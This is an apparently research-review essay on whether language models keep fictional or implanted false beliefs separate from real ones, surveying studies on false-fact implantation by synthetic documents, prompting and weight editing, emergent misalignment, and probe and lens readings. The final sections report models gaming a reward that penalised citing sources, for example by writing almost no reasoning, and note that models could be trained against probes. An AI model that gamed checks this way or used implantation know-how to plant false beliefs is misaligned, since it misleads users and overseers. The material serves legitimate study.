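The KaBLE benchmark tests whether models can acknowledge a belief that they take to be false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, with 13 tasks that vary who holds a belief and whether it is true. In the best-known task, a user writes "I believe that p" and asks the model whether the user believes that p. The correct answer is always yes. Models were right 92.1% of the time when p was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. When a third person held the false belief, accuracy was about 80.7%.

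A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that it covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, and that the newest models were over 90% accurate at judging whether statements were true. They also did better on beliefs, though unevenly. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they were 95% accurate on third-person false beliefs and 62.6% accurate on first-person ones.

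In these errors, as in Zhang's, the model's own view of p interferes with its report of what someone else believes. The cause is more likely a trained habit of correcting users than an inability to represent false beliefs, because that inability should make "James believes that p" about as hard as "I believe that p", and the results show a gap between the two. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) describes models correcting the user instead of acknowledging the belief. A model that replies "No, p is false" may have represented the user's belief correctly but answered whether p is true instead of whether the user believes it.

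KaBLE also allows a direct check on leakage. When Suzgun and colleagues asked models whether a false statement p was true, the models answered correctly 74.5% of the time. When the user first wrote "I believe that p", they answered correctly 77.4% of the time. On average, then, the user's belief didn't leak into the models' verdicts, and if anything it made them more likely to reject p.

That is encouraging for quarantine, but an average could hide some models that defer to the user and others that overcorrect. The task also includes only questions about p itself, so it would not detect a model that rejects the user's claim that a medicine is harmless but still plans a dose as though it were.

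### From direct answers to decisions

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026) examines how far a direct answer predicts a decision in models trained on falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text that named the wrong capital for certain countries, such as Berlin for France. They trained matched controls on the same text with the right capitals. The models then supplied answers for a game called Guess the Capital, which never appeared in their training.

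Each board in the game shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from training. The model answers seven questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the seven answers, so the pick can change only if the answers change. Any two cities differ on exactly four of the questions, so the false capital can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or if two do and it wins a tie-break.

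Tian and Rizoiu tested eight models after exposing them to 1,000 false statements about each capital. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often than in the controls.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in game: control → false training | Game accuracy: control → false training |
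|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The scoring rule corrects errors, so it might be hiding a larger change in the answers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, Tian and Rizoiu also give results for single questions that separate the two capitals. False training raised the share of answers favouring the false one from about 28% to 42.4%. If each such answer favours it independently with probability q, the chance that at least three of four do is

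4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

This is 7% for q = 0.28 and 21% for q = 0.424, close to the rates in the game. The calculation ignores ties and the other six cities, so the match is partly luck. Still, most of the gap seems to arise before the rule combines the answers. Training that completely reversed the model's direct preference changed a single indirect answer by only about 15 points.

The smallest model's inability to play the game explains part of this result, since its truthful control was right on only 56.5% of boards. It doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which used true capitals in the game 95.8% of the time and hardly used the false ones it gave when asked directly. By the functional criterion, "the capital of France is Berlin" seems to have acquired only a small part of a belief's role in that model, that of completing sentences about capitals.

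False training can also change a model's decisions while its direct answers stay correct. After training on 500 false statements per capital, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. On 63 boards, false training had turned a correct pick into the false capital, and 26 of these involved capitals that the model still got right when asked directly. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards. The preference for the right answer had survived but shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, measured as a difference in log probability per token. A leakage test that records only yes or no would miss this change until the preference crossed zero, by which time many decisions would already have changed.

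Tests should also look for errors other than the expected wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B picked the false capital 10.3 points more often after false training, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match can be a third city.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, out of 183 who faced legal action of some kind. When asked for summaries and briefings on the fires, models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. They often did so without giving the number, so checking only for "183" would have missed most of what they had picked up.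 The misleading wording produced the claim even when the posts gave the correct count of 24.

These falsehoods came from training on plain assertions, so they could not have leaked out of a fictional context. The method still applies to tests for belief boxes, which need to measure leakage in decisions as well as answers and compare it with a control exposed to the same amount of harmless text.

### Whether one belief predicts many outputs

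More capable models seem more consistent, at least on questions nobody has trained them to get wrong. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict a model's responses to many different requests. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment will score higher. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets at given odds.

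If z is the hidden degree of belief, the chance that a model says yes to decision j is

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)), and α and β describe how cautious and how consistent the model is with that request. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the outputs and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the predictions also worked for types of request, and whole domains, that hadn't been used to fit the equation.

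In this case the belief did spread, which seems to conflict with the capital game. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Tian and Rizoiu's models had at most 48 billion weights, and most had under ten billion. They learnt their false beliefs from repetitions of a few sentence patterns, while Smolin and Wilder's models formed a judgement from a full description of each case. A belief reached by weighing evidence may be better connected than one learnt by rote.

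The consistency of the 16 outputs doesn't show which box the judgements are in, because a model could be just as consistent when diagnosing a patient described as fictional. But the method could make a good leakage test. A researcher could use all 16 outputs to infer z for a question about the real world, once with a story in the prompt and once without, and compare the two values. This comparison would be much less sensitive to the wording of any one question.

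A leakage test would also have to hold the amount of reasoning fixed. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason, then questioned several copies that shared the same reasoning, and found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully along the way. If a story makes a model reason for longer, part of the apparent leakage could come from the extra reasoning.

### Other reasons for a high or low score

A model may repeat a false claim only because a user seems to want it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes prompts designed to distinguish this deference from a change in what the model knows. After a user has insisted on a wrong answer, one prompt tells the model to set aside the user's claims and answer from its own knowledge, and another asks the question in a fresh context. If the model then answers correctly, it was probably deferring to the user. If it doesn't, the claim may have had a deeper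 effect, although a very compliant model might also keep giving the wrong answer out of deference.

Another clue to leakage is whether a model names its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt and counted how often Qwen3-8B acted on them without mentioning their source. Before any special training, this happened in 9% of answers to simple questions. When the model used a false fact, it almost always attributed it to the prompt. An experimenter who counted all of these answers as leakage would have mistaken attributed claims for beliefs.

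Questions can also be ambiguous between the story and the real world. After the story about Anna's glaze, "Does hot tea dissolve red glaze?" has one correct answer in the story and another in the real world. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) uses both "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" to see whether models answer consistently. Only the second form is a fair test of leakage, but it also prompts the model to keep the story and the world separate. A more natural test would have the user move on from the story and ask for help choosing cups for a café.

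Single words also affect the answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, reports that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". A model asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is might therefore favour "blue" because of the verb. Stories that use the same verb but in which Anna is right would reveal this.

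A change in belief isn't always an error. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, measured the "belief pull" of a social media post, which is how far the post alone moves a model's belief from where it stands with an empty context. The formula is the same as for leakage. In artificial worlds where they could check every fact, they found similar patterns of response whether the posts supported the conclusion or only seemed to. Fiction can also be evidence, as when someone correctly learns from a historical novel that Napoleon was exiled to Elba. A leakage test should therefore use consequences that the story gives no reason to believe outside it.

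Plain failure to use a fact is the confound that spread was meant to catch, but spread doesn't catch all of it. A model might draw the right conclusion about Anna's cup and be unable to apply anything it has just read to a question about cafés. The remedy is to present the same premise as fact, for instance in a trade magazine's report that a new red glaze dissolves in hot tea, and measure

uptake = P(model accepts c in the real world | report) − P(model accepts c in the real world | no report)

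If uptake is 80 points and leakage is 2, the fictional frame is responsible for the difference. But if uptake is also 2, low leakage isn't evidence for or against quarantine, even if the spread is high.

Fragmentation, in which a system holds beliefs that it never brings together, can also look like quarantine. Even recent models answer some questions about a character's belief correctly and miss others that need the same reasoning. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives results on a benchmark that counts a case as correct only if the model gets every version of the question right. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people 87.5, while the best model in 2023 had scored 12.3. Likewise, a story's premise might have entered the model's own beliefs but not affect its answer to the question that the researcher happened to ask. As with Lewis's street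 and railway, the researcher can check by bringing both contents together, here in one question. If the model can then explain why tea would ruin Anna's cup but not the user's, it isn't just fragmented.

### What a clean result would establish

Suppose a model shows high spread, import and uptake, with leakage near zero, and this pattern holds in decisions as well as answers and across changes of wording and layout. Then the premise plays one role when the model reads it as fiction and another when it reads it as fact. Because the content is the same in both cases, the difference lies in how the model holds it. This meets the functional criterion for two boxes with respect to inference and action. Updating needs a separate test, such as whether a correction to the magazine's report changes the advice about cafés but not the verdict on Anna's cup.

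None of this would show how the network keeps the contents apart. A model with separate subspaces, one that tags each content and one that routes attention to the right clause could all produce Model A's row of figures. The pattern of errors doesn't distinguish these mechanisms either. Leakage that grew with story length would fit interference between overlapping subspaces, since more contents would be active at once. It would fit routing equally well, since with more clauses in the story, attention would go to the wrong one more often.

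The separation can lie outside the network. Zhang found that the leak stopped when the software running the game gave the model only what the character could observe. A player talking to that character would see perfect quarantine, but only because the software left the secret out of the prompt.

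## When behaviour and internal representation disagree

Leakage tests record only what a model says and does, and probes read only its activations. Several teams have used both on the same models, usually after trying to change the models' beliefs. When the results disagree, someone who accepts the functional criterion and someone who accepts the structural one may reach opposite verdicts on the same model. But the disagreement may be an artefact, for example if the probe and the behavioural test used different prompts.

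### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, implanted false facts in models and measured what they call belief depth along three axes. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. Robustness is whether it keeps the fact when challenged or told to scrutinise its own views. The third axis is whether the fact's internal representation resembles that of facts the model learnt in ordinary training. Generality and robustness are part of a belief's functional profile, while the third axis tests for an internal difference that could mark the fact as something other than a belief.

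They used 24 false facts in four groups, and in most experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Group | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the end of the model's training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

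The study compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. The first was a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, chosen as the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method related to ROME. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which another model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The target model trains on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

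One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, the team had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out at their operating temperatures. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led models to use false facts in tasks like these, except for the egregious ones in some tests, while weight editing did poorly. Models therefore generalize from a fact in a prompt much as they do from one learned in training.

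### Prompted facts that read as true and then collapse

Slocum and colleagues told each model that recent training had taught it something false and that it should answer from what it really believed. The prompted model and the model trained on synthetic documents responded differently. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters defeated an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. A model whose prompt gave the opposite result repeated it when asked an ordinary question, but gave the real result after this instruction. The model trained on synthetic documents still answered that the amendment had passed, with the invented margin of 52% to 48%.

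In four-turn debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models mostly kept asserting the facts they had been trained on, apart from some egregious ones, while the prompted models often gave theirs up. Slocum and colleagues also let a trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens, but this had almost no effect on its beliefs, and it rarely abandoned them partway through.

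The standard truth probes gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues fitted them on general-knowledge questions and applied them to questions about the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Both prompting and synthetic documents met this criterion for most facts outside the egregious group. So the probes classified these prompted falsehoods as true even though the model would abandon them after a single instruction.

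Under the functional criterion, the prompted model was only supposing that the amendment had passed, but if the probe's direction is the structural mark of belief, the model believed it. A difference in prompts could explain the conflict, because the probe used activations from a prompt that endorsed the false fact, whereas the model gave up the fact after a further instruction. If someone repeated the probe reading after that instruction and found that it had reversed, the two measures would agree. The direction would then mark something like "true according to this conversation", which is also a natural reading of the factuality directions that reversed partway through Lampinen and colleagues' conversations.

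A system may give up a claim that it did believe, because beliefs ought to respond to evidence. When Slocum and colleagues had a search tool return a detailed account of the true facts, even the models trained on synthetic documents gave up much of what they had learnt. Detailed search results supporting a false fact also moved a model without that training towards it. If a model kept its version of the Kansas vote after seeing the official result, that would show stubbornness rather than depth of belief. Robustness is therefore good evidence of belief only when the challenge adds pressure without adding much evidence.

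A test with higher stakes distinguishes pretence from belief more directly. Slocum and colleagues instructed one model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It dropped the subtle falsehoods and the false versions of past events much more often than a model trained to believe them. This difference is expected, because someone who believes a false fact has no reason to see the danger that can make a pretender stop.

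### Implanted facts that a probe can still pick out

The facts from synthetic documents produced the opposite disagreement. They passed most behavioural tests, but a more demanding probe could still detect many of them. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a linear probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The training labels counted the implanted falsehoods as false, so the method searched for any direction that still separated them from true statements. The resulting probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

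The falsehoods that the probes caught count as beliefs by the functional criteria, but structurally something still seems to set them apart. One reason for caution is that most of the behavioural results come from the 70-billion-weight model and these probes from a much smaller one. Slocum and colleagues also point out that a difference in representation needn't be disbelief. The implanted true facts help control for this, since a probe that merely detected synthetic training would misclassify them. When the team left those true facts out, the probes detected false versions of earlier events more easily, which suggests that a fact's origin does leave a trace.

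The team then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features one of these probes relied on. Besides ordinary features for truth and falsehood, it used features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contain words expressing surprise more often than web text does, so the probe may partly have been detecting an odd style. The hypothetical features are more interesting for belief boxes, because they could mean that the model represents implanted facts a little like suppositions. A researcher could test this by removing those features and seeing whether the model relies more on the implanted fact. Without such an intervention, it is unknown whether the model uses the difference that the probe detects.

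The probes' failures also don't establish Slocum and colleagues' claim that the undetected facts are linearly indiscriminable from real knowledge. Each topic's probe was trained on the other 59 topics, so its failure shows only that what distinguishes the other falsehoods doesn't distinguish this one. A different linear direction could still separate it from real knowledge. For events after the end of the training data, the model also had no contrary knowledge to overwrite, and it often favoured the false version even before it was trained on it. Undetected falsehoods of this kind are therefore weak evidence that training can move a content from one box to another.

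In some cases behaviour was inconsistent across tasks. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A probe that classifies the law as false would agree with the criticism and conflict with the problem-solving. This looks like fragmentation, because the model seems to have both laws available and to use whichever one the task triggers, much as Lewis had two incompatible pictures of Princeton. Asking the model to solve a problem and criticise its own solution in the same answer would be a better test than either task alone.

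The training also apparently made the models more likely to treat invented things as real even when the documents never mentioned them, which complicates the comparison further. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In 25 copies, each trained on synthetic documents about one false fact, the average was 0.343. Confidence in real things stayed about the same. A study that checks only the implanted fact could mistake this general shift for a specific belief, so it should also test falsehoods that the documents don't mention.

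### Labelling a document false and pretending that it is true

People can read a false claim with a warning attached and remember both. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model does the same during training by putting disclaimers at the top of the synthetic documents. One stated that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false account and identified its errors. Another presented the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

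The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. Yet when asked directly, a model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. The model could therefore use the label while reading, but after training it held the content without the label. In Cosmides and Tooby's terms, it lost the scope tag and treated the untagged content as true by default. By the functional criterion, the plausible falsehoods had entered the belief box.

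Changing the apparent credibility of the sources made little difference either. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, the models learnt the facts about equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models learn more from definitions with a reliable tag, but their model had first seen many cases in which the tag predicted which definitions were useful. A model that sees a disclaimer only beside one false fact has no such examples to learn from.

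An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each conversation's system prompt contained the false facts, a label marking them as false and an instruction to act as if they were true. When the team removed this prompt, the model no longer gave the false facts as answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary truth-telling alone. If so, training separated pretence from belief much as gradient routing separates Spanish from English, but without anyone assigning the regions.

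That is a structural explanation of a behavioural result, and other explanations are possible. The conversational format doesn't account for the effect by itself, because conversations with only a disclaimer still implanted the plausible facts. Removing the prompt doesn't account for it by itself either, because the standard recipe also put a meaningless marker before every document, and models kept the belief when the marker was gone. An instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents prevented uptake of egregious facts but only weakened uptake of plausible ones.

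The remaining problem is that the prompt in the conversations supplied the full false account as well as the instruction. Training puts less pressure on a model to store answers in its weights when it can copy them from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's experiments suggest that this doesn't always prevent storage. They trained models on documents with the relevant fact already in the system prompt, and at higher learning rates the models also came to believe the facts when the prompt was absent. The missing control is a system prompt that supplies the same account and labels it false, but doesn't ask the model to pretend. If that also prevented uptake, pretence would explain little of the result. If it didn't, researchers could remove candidate role-play components and check whether the false answers disappear while the model keeps its ordinary knowledge.

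### Similar behaviour, different truth readings

Role-play raises the same problem for a whole set of beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black turned models into 15 historical characters: ten real people, such as Darwin, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They compared false statements that each character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether transmits light, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

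They gave each trained model its own truth probe and rescaled the scores, so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. For a set S of false statements,

lift = mean score of S in the trained model − mean score of S in the original model

A lift of 1 would mean that the falsehoods had moved all the way to where the model represents truths. The team also measured two kinds of behaviour. In one test, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement, asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and counted how often the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they counted how often the model reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

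The weakest training consisted of 300 answers written in the character's voice. Character training first taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, the team used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

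| Training | Lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The measures give the same result for the first row. After training on answers in character, models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, so they had learnt the role. But they usually gave up the character's false beliefs under a mild challenge, often while still speaking as the character. They defended statements that were true both in the character's time and now 65% of the time, which rules out a general tendency to back down. Both criteria suggest that the model was attributing belief in the ether to Darwin, or at most pretending to share it.

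The other two rows are harder to interpret because their behaviour is similar but their lift differs. By the functional criterion, character training and emergent misalignment seem to have put false claims in the belief box to about the same degree. By the probe, emergent misalignment moved those claims more than twice as far. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment changes a model's view of the world, whereas character training only begins to. They rule out one confound, the amount of training, because a character model trained with the same recipe and number of examples still had less lift than the misaligned one.

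But the lift figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different layers and cover different statements, and this could account for much of the apparent disagreement. The +0.28 comes from layer 56 and the +0.12 from layer 30. At layer 56, the figure for character training is +0.20, although this measures how much further the character's own false beliefs moved than the falsehoods the character would have rejected. The +0.28 also covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, which moved more than any others. The 56% and 82% cover 390 statements in 13 categories, and some of those categories hardly moved, so the average lift over all 13 must be below +0.28 and might not exceed the figure for character training.

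The character models and the misaligned models may also behave less alike than they appear to. The character models kept their character's system prompt during the tests, whereas the study describes no such prompt for the misaligned models. If a model defends the ether only when prompted to be Darwin, the belief is still part of the role. Repeating the challenge without the prompt would show whether the model had adopted the belief. That would be a larger functional difference than six percentage points in defence.

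The emergently misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, but it defended 56% of the false claims that the team had attributed to it. It defended ordinary true claims only 35% of the time, so it wasn't simply refusing to back down. A model that believes a claim would normally both assert it unprompted and defend it. This model seems to defend the falsehoods unusually firmly once it has asserted them, but it seldom asserts them unprompted.

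The methods also rank differently depending on how the activations are read. Sturgeon and colleagues used the original model's probe to measure how far the scores of believed and rejected falsehoods changed, and called the difference between the two changes a protection gap.

| Method | Protection gap | Defends the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.93 | 14% |
| System prompt alone | +0.86 | not compared here |
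| Character training | +0.56 | 62% |

The training that produced the least commitment has the largest effect by this measure. This is probably because taking on a character lowers the scores of almost all statements, and the gap only measures how much less the scores fall for statements the character believes. The gap shows that the model has information about what Darwin thought, which would be true whether it had adopted his beliefs or was only playing him.

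Rotation of the truth direction isn't a reliable sign of changed beliefs either. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a cosine of about 0.58 between the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment as evidence of a changed worldview. But they describe the change after character training as only partial, even though the truth direction rotated further, with an average cosine of 0.40.

The best comparison pairs the two measures statement by statement. When challenged, the character models were more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores. The rate of defence rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the mean score to 27% at one standard deviation above it. The average correlation was 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. The probe and the behavioural test are therefore related, but a high probe score for a particular claim is a weak predictor of whether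 the model will defend it.

### When forecasts match and choices don't

When a new probe is fitted to each model, it is hard to tell whether a claim's score changed because the model represents the claim differently or because the probe's scale changed. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) avoided this problem by fitting a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B, using unrelated statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applying it unchanged to copies trained on synthetic documents about why people use AI assistants. They generated four sets of these documents from the same 1,625 scenarios, varying the motive attributed to most users, such as helping others or exploiting them.

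In each trained copy, this direction gave higher truth scores to the claims from that copy's own documents than to the competing claims. The effect held when the claims were negated, which is an important control because a direction that responded only to familiar wording would also have given the negated claims high scores. The models' stated opinions of users changed in the same way, so in this case the probe and direct questions gave matching results.

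The models' choices were less consistent with what they said. In a trust game, the model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to a partner. The partner receives three times that sum and decides how much, if anything, to give back. Kumar and colleagues showed models a record in which an AI user had been generous in ten earlier games. Models trained on stories of helpful users and models trained on stories of exploitative ones both expected to get about $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the models trained on stories of helpful users sent about $8.60, while the others sent only $3.70.

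The two groups' forecasts suggest that they expected similar returns, although their transfers alone would suggest otherwise. A transfer is a composite measure in Sternberg's sense, because it depends on desires as well as beliefs. The documents may have changed the models' desires, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a conflict between belief and representation. The training on exploitative users also raised scores on a test of manipulative and callous traits. But a general reluctance to part with money wouldn't explain the difference in transfers, because both groups sent about $9 after the same generous record when a random device rather than a person decided the return.

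The forecast and the transfer also came from separate calls, and the forecast was about sending the full amount, so a model may not have used its forecast when choosing. A researcher could change the forecast directly, by prompt or by intervention, and measure how much the transfer changes. Until then, the probe result is evidence that what the models represent as true about users in general has changed, but not that this change explains how they treat a particular user.

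### When a model shows no sign of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact in the marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, each with its own fact in the marked section. They then inserted facts that the model hadn't trained on. They defined the belief rate as

belief rate = answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt / all answers

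Like the sentence about the red cup, the marked section sets what is true for one prompt. On simple questions, training raised the belief rate from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 facts and to 0.86 with 10,000.

The formula is strict about citation, since someone can believe a claim and still mention its source. But it reveals a difference between models. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, training raised the share of answers that acted on the fact to about 0.9, while the share that did so without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. Sutradhar and Roger interpret this as the model following the tag. The larger model would have passed a generality test that ignored citations.

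To look for hidden doubts, they used the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for finding content that a model represents but doesn't mention. It builds on an older method, the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the output of the last layer, to see which words it favours. This can give a poor reading because later layers would normally transform the activation first. The Jacobian lens approximates that transformation with a matrix. For an activation h at layer l, the score of each possible token is an entry of

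W · norm(Jₗh)

Here Jₗ approximates how a small change at layer l would change the last layer's vector, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W turns the result into a score for each token. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the matrices on a small set of general texts. They then counted how many of the ten top-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

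The table gives this count at the end of the marked section, averaged over the middle layers.

| Model | Fact in the marked section | Falsity count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about that fact | False | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about a different fact | False | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe marked facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe marked facts | True | 0.010 |

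The original model apparently recognises the falsehoods, while the model trained to believe marked facts processes them much as it processes truths. When a user twice insisted that a fact was wrong, the trained model still asserted it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. If the lens is taken as the structural test, it does not distinguish the trained model's false facts from true ones, but those false facts fail the functional criterion about half the time.

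Part of the explanation may be that a model can suppose something, or attribute it to the prompt, without the word "false" coming up at any layer, so finding no sign of falsehood doesn't establish belief. The training texts could also have lowered the count without changing anything else. An editing step removed hedges and references to the true facts from the documents, so the model was trained on thousands of examples in which expressions of doubt never followed a marked falsehood. Since the lens reads what an activation would contribute to the output, it may simply detect that the model has learnt not to produce those words.

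One of Sutradhar and Roger's checks supports this worry. They placed plainly false statements in the system prompt without the marker. The count was 1.74 in the original model but 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones, which suggests that training had made them less likely to flag falsehoods in general. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change the main result, so a mismatch between the lens and the model doesn't explain it. The count also didn't predict which facts the model would hold on to (correlation 0.03). After a further stage of training, though, the model held on less often to facts with higher counts (correlation −0.37), so the lens seems to pick up something relevant to belief in that version.

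That further stage used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without naming the source anywhere, including in its written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate is defined in almost the same way. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the training could teach a model to stop mentioning the source without changing how much it believes the fact, so a high belief rate afterwards is harder to trust.

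Training can raise a model's score on a belief test without necessarily instilling the belief. In one failed run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left little room to mention the prompt. In another, 17% of the rewarded answers didn't really act on the belief. This is a problem for the functional criterion because a belief's role covers an open-ended range of inferences and actions, but any test samples only a few of them, and training can produce those few without the rest. Probes and lenses are vulnerable too, since someone could train a model directly against their readings.

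Tests that the reward didn't cover are therefore the most informative, and their results conflict here. After reinforcement learning, the share of facts that survived two rounds of pressure rose from 47% to 55%. But belief fell slightly on questions that assumed the true fact, where the model had to contradict the user to stay consistent. If the reward had deepened the belief and not just hidden its source, both measures should have risen.
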